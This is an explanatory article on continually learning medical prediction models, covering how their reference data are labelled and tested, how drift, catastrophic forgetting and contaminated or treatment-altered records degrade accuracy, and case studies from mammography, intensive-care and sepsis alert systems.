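# Protecting the reference data of continually learning medical algorithms, and detecting drift and contamination

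## What a continually learning medical algorithm learns from

A clinical prediction model is a computer program that takes facts about a patient, such as a scan, blood results or vital signs, and estimates the chance that the patient has a disease, will develop one, or will die within some period. Developers build most of these models by machine learning. They collect records of past patients whose outcomes are known, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs closely match those outcomes.

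Many models are locked at that point, meaning they give the same output for the same input until their maker issues a new version. A locked model can lose accuracy as hospitals buy new scanners, treat different patients and revise their definitions of disease. The alternative is continual learning, which means updating a model with new data over time while trying to keep what it has already learned.

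The drawback of continual learning is that the model continues to depend on records, including some that did not exist when the developers first tested it. The most important of these are called reference data. They are the labelled training records, the held-out test cases and the monitoring baseline on which the model's updates and checks depend.

### One record through the update cycle

In this invented example, a model estimates a 68-year-old woman's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, while she is in intensive care. The example follows the cycle of a prototype that Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues ran on archived intensive-care data (*AEGIS*, 2026).

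The model takes inputs from the patient's monitor and the laboratory and returns a sepsis risk of, say, 0.62. This is above the hospital's cut-off, so an alert goes to the ward. A doctor examines her, orders blood cultures and starts antibiotics. Days later, a reviewer or a software rule applied to her chart determines whether she had sepsis, and that result becomes her label. Her inputs and label then join the training set. The developers retrain the model and test the new version on patients whose data were not used in training. If it passes, they release it, and her record then influences the risk estimates for later patients.

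Afdideh and colleagues started with 8,134 training records. In each of the next five rounds, they added roughly 1,630 records from the same hospital and retrained the model, ending with 16,268 records. They tested each candidate model on the same 4,067 held-out patients and used fixed rules to assign it to approval, conditional approval, clinical review or rejection.

The woman's label was assigned after she received antibiotics. If early treatment stopped the infection, her chart may show no sepsis, and her case enters the training set as a false alarm.

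### Where labels come from, and how late they arrive

The label takes the longest to obtain of any item in the cycle and is the least certain. *Applications of continual learning machine learning in clinical practice* (Lee and Lee, 2020) describes three clinical settings for continual learning, which differ mainly in how the label is produced.

In diagnosis, a specialist supplies the correct answer. The model gives its answer on a new image while the specialist grades the same image against the reference standard, the method that developers accept as giving the true answer. The grade then goes into training. Lee and Lee regard grading as the bottleneck because every new image needs human time. They also consider this setting comparatively safe, since the model's performance while it learns does not directly affect patients. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*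 describes a platform called NeoMedSys that works roughly this way. Radiologists send new scans to an annotation tool, label them and correct the outlines, and the corrected cases are used to retrain the model in near real time.

A good reference standard takes a lot of work to produce. Fibresolve is a program that reads chest CT scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lung. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) tested it against diagnoses from multidisciplinary discussion, with surgical tissue available for 94.7% of the 300 patients. Hardly any hospital could label a stream of routine scans this thoroughly. The easier alternative is software that extracts labels from the text of radiology reports. *Identifying and understanding significant change due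 to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026), a review by an expert group of the UK medicines regulator (MHRA), warns that ambiguous wording in those reports produces inaccurate labels, notably for "No Finding".

When an algorithm predicts a future outcome, its label becomes available once enough time has passed. In Lee and Lee's example, the algorithm predicts death from any cause within three months, so at three months the outcome is known and goes back into the model without any grading. An update built on 1 June can therefore use complete outcomes only for patients scored by 1 March, and it misses anything that changed in the hospital in April. Deaths are also labelled sooner than survivals, because a patient who dies in the first week has a label that week, while a survivor has none until the three months are up. A team that adds each record as soon as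 its label exists will therefore fill its newest data with deaths. In a hospital study of model updating, *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment* (2025), the best results came from updating every 120 days on the previous 60 days of data, a window that allowed for late labels.

Lee and Lee call prediction a safer place to try continual learning because the standard of care does not change, but that is true only while nobody acts on the score. The sepsis model above makes a prediction, but its alert changes treatment, so it mostly belongs in the remaining setting.

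In treatment decisions, the model chooses or proposes the care itself, such as a drug dose or ventilator settings, and the label is how the patient then fares. The label still takes time to arrive, and a worse problem is that it covers only the treatment given. If the model proposes a high dose and the patient recovers, the record doesn't show what a low dose would have done. Lee and Lee point out that no separate data exist for testing such a model's safety, because the model influences the outcomes that would serve as the test. A faulty version can also harm patients before its outcomes are known.

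### How to tell whether a model is accurate

Ten invented patients are enough to introduce the usual measures. The last column gives the risks predicted by a second model, which are half the first model's for every patient.

| Patient | Had the condition? | Predicted risk | Halved risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| B | yes | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| C | yes | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| D | yes | 0.30 | 0.15 |
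| E | no | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| F | no | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| G | no | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| H | no | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| I | no | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| J | no | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Suppose the hospital acts on any risk of 0.50 or more. The original model then flags patients A, B, C and E. Its sensitivity, the share of patients with the condition whom it flags, is three of four, or 75%. Its specificity, the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag, is five of six, or 83%, and both measures depend on the cut-off.

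AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The table contains 4 × 6 = 24 pairs of one patient with the condition and one without. The model orders 22 of them correctly and wrongly ranks D below E and F, so its AUROC is 22/24, or about 0.92.

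A model is well calibrated when its predicted risks match observed frequencies. The ten risks add up to 4.0 and four patients had the condition, so the model is well calibrated overall. A fuller check would repeat this comparison within bands of low, medium and high predicted risk.

Halving the risks keeps the patients in the same order, so AUROC is still 0.92. But the predicted risks now add up to 2.0, while there are four actual cases, and no patient reaches the 0.50 threshold, so sensitivity is zero.

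In the final round of the AEGIS experiment, Afdideh and colleagues added 25,000 records with deliberately corrupted labels and measurements to the training set. On the held-out patients, sensitivity fell from 0.824 to 0.428 and specificity rose from 0.856 to 0.999, but AUROC barely changed, from 0.919 to 0.912. A team that monitored only AUROC could have released a model that missed more than half of the sepsis cases.

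### Three kinds of reference data, three ways to fail

A model trained on corrupted records learns their errors. In that final AEGIS round, the bad batch made up slightly over half of the training set, and the candidate model reproduced its errors. The candidate failed the rules because its sensitivity was below the minimum of 0.65. This check worked only because the records of the 4,067 test patients were still clean.

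A compromised test set can make bad updates look good enough to approve. If nobody investigated patient D, whom the model missed, any further and the chart lists D as healthy, sensitivity becomes three of three. All 21 pairs are then in the right order, so AUROC is 1. One wrong label in ten has made a flawed model look perfect. That label belongs to the patient the model missed, and missed diagnoses tend to occur in the same cases that the model gets wrong.

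Test cases can mislead even when every label is right. *Learning, Potential, and Retention* (Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues, 2026), by scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), considers what happens when developers refresh the test set each time they update the model. In its worked example, performance rises from 0.6 to 0.8 after an update, but only because the new test cases are easier. Running the old model on the new cases reveals this, because it also scores 0.8.

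The baseline is the sample or period with which a monitoring team compares incoming data, and a poorly chosen one can hide change. If a hospital draws its baseline from the month after a scanner upgrade, later images from that scanner will look normal, even though the model learned from images taken before the upgrade. A baseline that moves forward every month can also hide slow change, because each month closely resembles the last.

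Even a sound monitoring baseline cannot replace a test set, because it checks only incoming data. In an earlier AEGIS round, the incoming batch was clean and its drift score was 0.000, but records from a second hospital had already entered the training set. Comparing the model's results on the held-out patients with the first model's revealed the effect, a fall in sensitivity from 0.723 to 0.702.

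### Catastrophic forgetting

Accurate new records can damage a model too. Training on them can overwrite what the model learned from earlier data, which is called catastrophic forgetting. *Continual Learning in Medical Image Analysis* (Kumari, Chauhan and colleagues, 2023) attributes this to how neural networks are trained. A network has one set of weights, and training on a first dataset tunes them to that dataset. Further training on a second dataset adjusts the same weights to fit the second, without protecting the values that suited the first.

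Updating a network on new data can make it much less accurate on data it learned earlier. In *Domain-incremental white blood cell classification with privacy-aware continual learning*, Kumari, Bozorgpour and colleagues (2025) trained a network to distinguish three types of white blood cell, using image collections from four centres one after another. When the network was simply updated on each new collection, its final average accuracy across all four was about 60%, compared with 88% when it was trained on all four together. Accuracy on collections it had already learned dropped by about 35 percentage points on average as later ones were added. The task stayed the same, and only the laboratories, the stains and the source of the cells (blood or bone marrow) differed.

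The obvious way to prevent forgetting is to retrain on all the data, old and new. Lee and Lee doubt that hospitals can often do this, since it takes heavy computing and patients' consent may not cover keeping their data for later training. Mixing just 40 old images into later training raised the average in the blood-cell experiment to about 69%, still far below 88%. Old training records thus have a protective value that is easy to overlook when someone proposes to delete them. So do old test cases, because a test set made up only of recent patients cannot reveal forgetting.

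### Which kinds of model are in clinical use

A locked model does not change after release. A periodically updated model, which Burgon and colleagues call "adaptive", changes in distinct, numbered versions, and developers can test each version before it is used on patients. An autonomously updating model learns from a constant stream of data and changes with each new case or batch, without anyone approving the update.

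As of late 2026, nearly every medical algorithm on the market is locked between versions. The FDA had cleared or authorised more than 1,500 machine-learning devices by June 2026. Afdideh and colleagues describe marketed devices as generally locked, with any later change subject to controlled validation. China does not allow devices to learn while in use, according to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*. In the European Union, the burden of reassessment often leads manufacturers to sell a static model, according to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications*.

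Planned updating is legal in the United States but rare. One route is a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which the FDA authorises with a device to cover specified later changes. *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) found PCCPs for 43 (5.4%) of 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026).

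Fibresolve is one of the few documented cases of a periodic update, and a modest one. Its second version adds age, sex and a breathing test to the CT scan. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues tested both versions on the same locked set of 300 patients. Sensitivity rose from 41.0% to 44.6%, which means the second version detected three more of the 83 patients with the disease, and specificity rose from 86.6% to 88.0%. The developers trained the new part on the same group of patients as the original, so the update involved no learning from patients seen after release.

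Automated insulin pumps, which adjust their dosing to one person, are the clearest exception to the general picture. *Practical considerations for using concentrated U200 insulin in automated insulin delivery systems* (Marks, Chu and colleagues, 2025) describes several in everyday use. The iLet starts from the user's weight and then adapts doses to the record of past insulin and glucose. The Omnipod 5 sets its background rate from a weighted average of recent daily insulin totals. These pumps update themselves without anyone's approval, but each draws on a single user's history. A diagnostic or predictive device that retrains itself without supervision on pooled records from many patients appears to remain a research idea.

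An algorithm can also adapt while its weights stay frozen. *Design and Internal Validation of an AI‐Assisted Clinical Decision Support System* describes a telemedicine system for rural Rajasthan that never changes its main network's weights, but adapts by changing the set of verified consultation records that the network uses for each new patient. The same symptoms can then produce a different answer a month later, so by the definition above the system is not locked. A bad record in the set could affect patients without any retraining.

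### Drift and contamination

Drift is a change over time in the inputs, the outcomes or the relation between them. Rotalinti and colleagues classify drift by comparing an earlier batch of data (batch 1) with a later one (batch 2). X stands for the inputs, y for the outcome, and P for how often each value occurs.

Covariate drift is a change in the distribution of the inputs, written P₁(X) ≠ P₂(X). In one example from the review, a software update to mammography equipment slightly altered the images, and an unchanged AI system began to recall three times as many women for further tests.

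Target drift is a change in how common the predicted outcome is, or in how people record it, so that P₁(y) ≠ P₂(y). During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, pneumonia became far more common than in the data used to train earlier models.

Concept drift is a change in the relation between inputs and outcome, written P₁(y|X) ≠ P₂(y|X), where P(y|X) is the probability of the outcome y given the inputs X. For example, doctors diagnose diabetes when HbA1c, a blood measure of average glucose, reaches a set threshold. If a revised guideline lowers that threshold, a patient with the same blood result can be reclassified from healthy to diabetic.

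The formulas for the types of drift overlap. Take a test with 75% sensitivity and 83% specificity. If 10% of patients have the disease, about one in three positive results is correct; if 20% have it, more than half are. Only the frequency of the disease has changed, not how it appears in each patient, but this also changes P(y|X), the probability of disease given the test result. The change therefore counts as both target drift and concept drift. The survey by Kumari and colleagues avoids the overlap with stricter definitions. Concept drift, for instance, requires the distributions of inputs and outcomes to stay the same while the relation between them changes. Real events seldom fit such definitions. COVID-19 vaccination made the disease rarer and infection less deadly, and Rotalinti and colleagues class it as both target and concept drift.

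Contamination is the presence of incorrect records or labels in reference data, whether by accident or by intent. Data poisoning is deliberate contamination meant to change what a model learns. Contamination differs from drift, in which the world or its measurement has changed and the records correctly reflect the new state. The MHRA group does not fully separate the two, since it lists inconsistent labelling among the causes of concept drift. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026) comes closer to separating them. It lists data drift and labelling errors as distinct risks and covers maliciously poisoned data under cybersecurity.

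Distinguishing drift from contamination matters because they call for opposite remedies. After drift, a team may well want to retrain on the new records because they are the good ones, but retraining on contaminated records spreads the error. The team may not be able to tell from an alarm which problem it faces. In the AEGIS experiment, a batch with grossly rescaled measurements and the batch with corrupted labels and measurements both received the maximum drift score of 1.000. If only the labels had been corrupted, a score computed from the inputs would not have changed.

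A single event can also cause both drift and contamination. Insulin pumps expect a standard strength called U100, but some people with high insulin needs fill them with U200, which contains twice as much insulin in the same volume. The FDA has not approved this use, and the insulin's package insert advises against it. The effect of each "unit" the pump delivers doubles on the day of the switch, which is concept drift. The pump's log is also false from that day, because it records 60 units when the body receives 120. Omnipod 5 sets its background insulin at half of the recent daily total. For someone who used 120 units a day before the switch, it would use the old history to set 60 units of background insulin but actually deliver 120. Marks and colleagues therefore tell users of the iLet, the Omnipod 5 and Medtronic's 780G to erase the learned history before switching. The 780G allows this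 only once in the life of the pump, so a user who later returns to U100 cannot erase the history again.

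## How a deployed clinical model loses accuracy without anyone noticing

A clinical prediction model can lose accuracy when an engineer updates a scanner, doctors order blood tests less often, or a pandemic changes which patients are in the hospital. Staff often don't know what changed or when, and the model keeps running as before.

### Why the failure is silent

The software gives no warning when a model loses accuracy. The model calculates a score from whatever numbers it receives, and a score based on misleading inputs looks as plausible as an accurate one.

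Outcomes could reveal the error, but they arrive late. The UK invites women for breast screening every three years, so if a model overlooks a cancer, the diagnosis may come only when the woman notices a lump or attends her next screening. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested a Google system that reads mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) and needed 39 months of follow-up to count such cancers.

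Problems that affect only some patients are easy to miss in an average. In the same study, the Google system would have recalled 6.3% of women for further tests when the images came from an older Hologic machine, the Lorad Selenia, and 10.9% when they came from a newer one, the Selenia Dimensions. The newer machine supplied only 4,692 of about 82,500 examinations, so the combined rate was 6.6%, which would not prompt anyone to investigate.

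Splitting the results by subgroup helps only if each subgroup has enough cases. Kelly and colleagues estimate that measuring sensitivity to within five percentage points requires 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers per subgroup, or 10,000 to 15,000 examinations. When they later ran the system on new patients at 12 London sites for about two months, there were 73 cancers across all the sites.

Clinicians can't easily notice a decline in accuracy because they see one patient at a time. If a well-calibrated model gives a risk of 20%, four out of five such patients will not have the condition, so a single false alarm is not evidence of a fault. To see a pattern, someone has to store the model's scores and compare them with what happened to the patients. Few hospitals do this routinely, and Noori, Boussina and colleagues found no widely adopted standard for recording each use of a model (*A global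 log for medical AI*, 2025). They proposed one, called MedLog, and two of the cases below come from hospitals that tried it.

### New machines and software updates

Breast screening provides the clearest examples. The equipment update that Rotalinti and colleagues cite took place in the screening service of Grampian, in north-east Scotland. Researchers ran a commercial system, Mia, on 55,916 past examinations from 2016 to 2019. Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women at the manufacturer's preset threshold, whereas the service had recalled 5.0%. Mia still ranked the women well, with an AUROC of 0.95, but its scores on these machines were too high for the threshold.

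The manufacturer then calculated a higher threshold from a sample of the local images. With this threshold, Mia's recall rate jumped on four of the five machines, on different dates. The image metadata showed that each jump coincided with an update of the machine's software from version 1.7 to 1.8. Mia's monthly recall rate ranged from 8.3% to 13.2% on the old version and from 23.8% to 38.6% on the new one. The different dates make other explanations unlikely, since a change in the women attending would probably have affected all the machines at once. The update did not noticeably affect the human readers, so their work gave no sign of a problem.

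Setting separate thresholds for the two software versions lowered Mia's recall rate to 13.0%. At those thresholds, it still flagged 277 of 303 cancers, 16 more than the first human reader. Mia's ranking of cases was therefore still useful, even though the earlier threshold had failed. To reset the threshold, the researchers had to supply 35 extra cases because the updated machines had imaged so few women with cancer.

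Google's system had similar trouble in London. Kelly and colleagues set its thresholds using images from about 2016, then ran it silently in the winter of 2023–24, scoring 9,266 new examinations without using the scores in care. After two weeks they checked the recall rate, because outcomes were not yet available. They wanted the system's rate to stay within two percentage points of the first human reader's. At one screening service the system recalled 11.3% of women against the reader's 3.8%, and at the other 12.3% against 5.3%. After they reset the thresholds, the rates were 6.7% against 4.7% at the first service and 10% against 4.7% at the second, so the second still missed the target. AUROC was 0.98 on both the old and the new images, which again suggests that the problem was the threshold.

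Kelly and colleagues attribute the shift to several changes over those eight years, including newer machines, more selective human readers and a different mix of cases. The newer machines included the Selenia Dimensions, which was also used in Grampian. Two unrelated products therefore recalled too many women on the same type of machine, after their developers had set the thresholds largely on other equipment.

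New equipment can also lower scores, which is more dangerous because a programme notices extra recalls sooner than missed cancers. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran the commercial system ProFound AI on 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening programme, taken in 2022 and 2023 on three makes of machine. The system scores each mammogram from 0 to 100. After adjustment for age, breast density and other factors, the mean score was 6.4 on the Philips machine, 15.8 on the GE and 16.6 on the Siemens.

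Blum and colleagues first calculated that a threshold of 23 best balanced sensitivity and specificity across all the images. They then calculated the best threshold for each machine. The table shows how many cancers the system would have missed, out of those the screening programme found.

| Machine | Its own threshold | Flagged at 23 | Flagged at own threshold | Cancers missed at 23 | Cancers missed at own threshold |
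|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 37 | 23.5% | 12.9% | 2 of 62 | 4 of 62 |
| GE | 30 | 22.7% | 17.2% | 2 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Philips | 16 | 5.0% | 8.4% | 12 of 33 | 8 of 33 |
| All | – | 18.6% | 12.7% | 16 of 115 | 14 of 115 |

A mammogram with a score of 20 would fall below the threshold on the Siemens machine and above it on the Philips. Separate thresholds cut the number of flagged mammograms by almost a third, but the system still missed about a quarter of the cancers on the Philips machine. Lowering the threshold to catch more of them would also flag more healthy women, so the system may also rank patients less well on that machine. The evidence for this is weak because it rests on only 33 cancers. Blum and colleagues also chose and tested the thresholds on the same images, which tends to make results look better than they would on new images.

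They suspect that the system had seen too few Philips images in training. According to an executive of the manufacturer, most of the training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. But the system had a licence for all the machines in the programme, and at first neither the programme nor its radiologists knew that the scores differed. The study compares machines rather than time periods, but a clinic that switches machines would see the same difference as sudden covariate drift. One of the six Swiss sites changed its machine during the study.

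### Missing and outdated measurements

Scores can also be wrong because nobody has taken a measurement recently. BEACON is an early-warning model in the intensive care unit of the University Hospital of Bern. Every five minutes it estimates, among other things, a patient's risk of circulatory failure within eight hours. One of its main inputs is lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. The model receives blood pressure continuously, but a new lactate value requires a blood sample.

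Noori and colleagues logged 223,840 BEACON predictions for 212 admissions over about three months. In the eight hours before a circulatory failure, when the risk should have been high, the mean predicted risk was 0.18 if the last lactate result was less than two hours old, but 0.01 if it was more than 22 hours old.

The likely cause is how doctors order tests. They measure lactate more often in patients who worry them, so in past records a long gap between tests usually means that the patient seemed well. *Machine learning for early prediction of circulatory failure* (Hyland, Faltys and colleagues, 2019) reports that the circulatory failure model's inputs included how often staff measured each variable. A model trained on such inputs can learn to lower its risk estimate when no test has arrived for a while. This works for most patients, but it fails for the patients an early-warning system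 is meant to find, those whose deterioration the staff have not yet noticed.

The developers had anticipated this problem and, according to Noori and colleagues, altered the test data to imitate measurements at regular intervals. They found only a minor effect, but the test missed the problem because of how they had labelled the data. Their definition of circulatory failure required a lactate value, plus either low blood pressure or drugs to support the circulation. If the lactate or blood pressure value was missing, they could not tell whether the patient was in circulatory failure, so they labelled that moment "ambiguous" and left it out of both training and testing. This removed the situations in which lactate results become outdated, although BEACON scores those moments on the ward.

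Part of the fall in predicted risk may be reasonable, since a patient who goes a day without a lactate test has often looked stable. But the model still fails to rank patients correctly, because a patient about to deteriorate can score below a stable patient with a recent test. Lowering the threshold would not solve this, because a threshold low enough to catch a risk of 0.01 would probably set off alarms for much of the ward.

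This failure can occur without anything changing, so it is not drift. A monitoring baseline drawn from BEACON's first month would not reveal it.

Researchers found the missing alarms by examining the logs, since staff have no way of noticing an alarm that never sounds. The clinicians had noticed the opposite problem, frequent alarms just after admission. The logs confirmed that 16.5% of all alarms came in the first hour, and the team then suppressed alarms in that hour.

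The missing alarm may also prolong the error, because a patient with a wrongly low score may be less likely to get the lactate test that would correct it. Within four hours of a circulatory alarm, 74% of patients had a new lactate test, compared with 60% in randomly chosen periods without an alarm. Noori and colleagues caution that doctors may have ordered the tests because they saw the deterioration themselves.

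Other models rely on clinicians' suspicions in a similar way. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) discusses an early version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which many US hospitals have used. Its AUROC was 0.62 across all predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, but 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, across only those made before the first sign that staff were planning treatment. The two figures cover different sets of predictions, so the gap does not measure exactly how much the model relied on clinicians' suspicions. In a comparable test of an updated version, AUROC fell only from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90, so a sepsis model need not depend this heavily on them.

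### Changes in patients and their behaviour

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the Epic Sepsis Model's alerts before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. Three weeks before, the hospitals had 10,159 patients and 953 alerts a day, or 9% of patients. Three weeks after, they had 6,634 patients and 1,363 alerts a day, or 21%.

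The hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so many healthier patients were no longer there, but that can explain only part of the increase. If only patients without alerts had left, the same 953 alerts would have amounted to 14% of those who remained. The rest of the increase came from additional high scores, and Wong and colleagues did not check how many of the patients with those scores had sepsis. The patients may have been sicker, in which case the higher scores may have been correct. The alert threshold therefore no longer suited the workload, but the figures do not establish that ranking or calibration got worse.

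Nurses noticed this failure because every alert gave them more work. After they complained, the University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission.

A decline that creates no extra alerts can go unnoticed for years. The US Veterans Health Administration uses the Care Assessment Needs score to estimate a patient's chance of being admitted to hospital or dying within 90 days. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) recalculated the score for more than five million veterans a year and treated the top 10% as high-risk. The share of this high-risk group who were admitted or died fell from 18.3% for the 2016 scores to 14.3% for the 2020 scores. Kolla and colleagues estimate that this meant 18,288 more false positives. Yet overall accuracy, the share of all veterans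 the score classified correctly, was 89.9% in both years, because most veterans are neither flagged nor admitted and these easy cases dominate the figure.

The published rates suggest that the share of correct flags fell because admission or death became rarer. The outcome rate dropped from 3.8% to 3.0% of veterans, but the score still flagged a tenth of them. In both years it flagged about 48% of the veterans who went on to be admitted or die, so its ranking of patients seems not to have worsened. With that detection rate unchanged, the rarer outcome alone would lower the share of correct flags to about 14.4%. The drop in the outcome rate is target drift, and a threshold defined as a fixed share of patients could not adjust to it. Kolla and colleagues found no significant decline before the pandemic. They discovered the later decline by reviewing past records, and published it more than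 four years after the last of the scores.

The Mount Sinai hospitals in New York use an Epic model to predict which patients will miss an appointment, based on the appointment's details and the patient's history. Noori and colleagues analysed 2.9 million of these predictions from May to December 2025. The model's AUROC was a modest 0.646 on ordinary days and fell by up to 0.084 during severe weather, to about 0.56. The share of missed appointments, normally 18.8%, rose by an average of 5.5 percentage points during severe weather. The model ranked patients less accurately because storms temporarily kept people at home who would normally turn up.

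The model was also poorly calibrated in good weather. It overestimated the no-show rate for morning, afternoon and night appointments by 5 to 13 percentage points. For evening appointments, it predicted a no-show rate of 31.7%, but the actual rate was 58.5%. Evening clinics offered a different mix of services, with women's health making up 42.2% of their appointments compared with 5.9% at other times. Evening appointments accounted for only 2,122 of the 2.9 million predictions, so the error on them shifted the overall average by only about 0.02 percentage points. The researchers found these problems afterwards, by splitting the log by time of day and matching it with National Weather Service records.

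### Loss of accuracy and harm to patients

None of these studies measured whether a model's errors harmed patients. The errors in the mammography studies could not have done so, because the Scottish and Swiss teams used past images and the London team did not use the scores in patients' care. Radiologists had already found all 12 cancers that ProFound AI missed on the Philips machine at the general threshold. If the system decided alone, such cancers could go undetected, but Blum and colleagues say that using it this way would be neither ethical nor legal.

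Staff did receive the remaining models' outputs, but the evidence concerns workload and statistics. Wong and colleagues counted alerts but did not follow the patients. At Mount Sinai, schedulers could use the predictions to overbook clinics or call patients, but Noori and colleagues did not measure the effects of wrong predictions. The Veterans Health Administration used its score to define the high-risk group in a measure of access to palliative care. Kolla and colleagues showed that the extra false positives made this measure less reliable, which makes planning harder but does not by itself mean that any veteran received worse care.

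BEACON's alerts went to doctors during a randomised trial that compares care with and without them and records deaths within 28 days. The trial can show whether BEACON helps overall, but it was not designed to measure any harm from outdated lactate values. To establish such harm, an investigator would have to find patients who deteriorated despite a low predicted risk and judge whether an alert would have changed their treatment. These patients' charts contain no false alert to prompt an inquiry, so the investigator would need the stored scores to find them.

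## How errors, feedback, AI-written records and tampering get into reference data

The usual remedy for a model that has lost accuracy is to retrain it on recent records, which works only if those records are sound. Some contain ordinary mistakes. Others correctly show an outcome that the model's own alert changed. Software now drafts part of many charts, and whatever it leaves out can also be missing from the training data. An attacker could also alter records.

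### Ordinary errors

A correct number can mislead if its unit gets lost. Artsi, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, point out that laboratories in the United States report HbA1c as a percentage, while those in the UK and the European Union use millimoles per mole. The usual threshold for diabetes is 6.5% or 48 mmol/mol. If someone merges the two kinds of record and drops the units, a healthy British patient's 36 would be read as diabetes because it is above 6.5. This mistake is easy to find, because no patient has an HbA1c of 36% and a plot of the merged values shows two separate clusters. Mixed units are harder to detect in body weight, because 150 is ordinary in pounds and possible in kilograms, so a range check would accept it. The only sign may be a jump in average weight at one hospital or from a particular date.

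Changes in coding cause a similar jump, often in many variables at once. In 2008 the Beth Israel Deaconess hospital in Boston replaced the record system in its intensive care units. Zhou, Chen and Lipton (2023), in *Evaluating Model Performance*, cite an earlier study in which the AUROC of models predicting death dropped suddenly at that point. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, used records from the same hospital but first matched the old and new codes for each measurement. They did not see the same drop, which they attribute to the matching. If they are right, the models failed because measurements such as blood pressure were now recorded under different codes, even though the patients and their care had not changed much.

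The definition of an outcome can change. Until 2016 the usual definition of sepsis relied on general signs of inflammation, and since then it has required organ dysfunction. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, a review of trial designs, reports that models trained on the old definition perform erratically against the new one. The change of definition is drift, and each label may have been correct when it was assigned. But a training set that spans 2016 and records sepsis in a single column mixes two different outcomes, which is contamination. A typical sign is a sudden change in the recorded rate of sepsis without a matching change in patients' temperatures or blood results.

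Reference data can include the same patient twice. A hospital may register a woman under two spellings of her name, or receive a second copy of her record when she transfers from another site. Counting her twice in training rarely matters much. Duplication does more harm if one copy goes into the training set and the other into the test set, because the model has already learned the answer to that test case. Continual learning makes this split more likely, since each new batch may include returning patients who are already among the held-out cases. The signs are identical birth dates and laboratory values under different patient numbers, and better results on the test set than on new patients.

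Automatic extraction of labels from reports can introduce errors on a much larger scale. Ambiguous phrases such as "cannot exclude pneumonia" are one cause, but when a finding is rare, most of the positive labels from even a good extractor can be wrong. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 reports describe a fracture, and that the software correctly classifies 95% of the reports that describe one and 95% of those that don't. It labels 19 of the 20 fracture reports correctly, but it also labels 49 of the other 980 reports as fractures. So 49 of the 68 fracture labels in the training set, or 72%, are false.

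Monitoring the incoming images will not reveal these errors, so someone has to reread the reports. In this example, a random sample of 100 would contain only about seven of the positive labels, so rereading the positives separately is better.

### Treatment that prevents the predicted outcome

A model can contaminate its own training data by working well. For example, 100 patients on a ward might share the same pattern of blood results and vital signs, and 40 of them would deteriorate without treatment. The model has learned this from older records and gives each patient a 40% risk. That is above the hospital's alert threshold of 30%, so all 100 trigger an alert. Doctors treat them, which halves the risk, and only 20 deteriorate.

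The hospital now has records of 100 patients with this pattern, 20 of whom had bad outcomes. A model retrained on those records learns a risk of 20%, which is below the threshold, so the next 100 such patients get no alert. If doctors depend on the alert to start treatment, 40 of these patients deteriorate. The table shows this example over three versions of the model, each trained only on the patients seen under the previous version.

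| Model version | Risk it has learned | Alert at 30%? | Patients who deteriorate, per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40% | yes | 20 |
| After one retraining | 20% | no | 40 |
| After two retrainings | 40% | yes | 20 |

Every label here is accurate, since the patients recorded as stable were stable. The contamination arises because the developers take 20% to be the risk for patients with this pattern, when it is their risk after an alert and treatment.

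The effect would be weaker in real hospitals. If doctors treat only a share *s* of the patients with alerts, the recorded risk is 40% × (1 − *s*/2), which drops below the 30% threshold once they treat more than half. Keeping the original records also slows the change. If developers add new records to them and doctors treat every patient with an alert, the learned risk reaches 30% when the two sets are equal in size and falls below it as more new records are added.

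A calibration check favors the wrong version of the model. Before retraining, the model predicts a 40% risk but the rate in recent records is 20%, so it seems to overestimate risk by a factor of two. After retraining, it predicts 20%, which matches the records of other patients from the same period. The retrained version therefore passes the check that the more useful earlier version failed, even though it would leave patients without an alert. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) describes the general problem that when an existing score already guides treatment, a new score fitted to the resulting data is miscalibrated.

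Measured AUROC can mislead in the same way. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* reports a simulation with a published hospital model. The researchers assumed that some patients with high scores received extra treatment, which prevented the bad outcome in some cases, and changed the outcome labels to match. AUROC fell sharply as treatment became more frequent and more effective, although the model had not changed. A hospital that blamed the model for such a fall might retrain or abandon it even though it was preventing harm.

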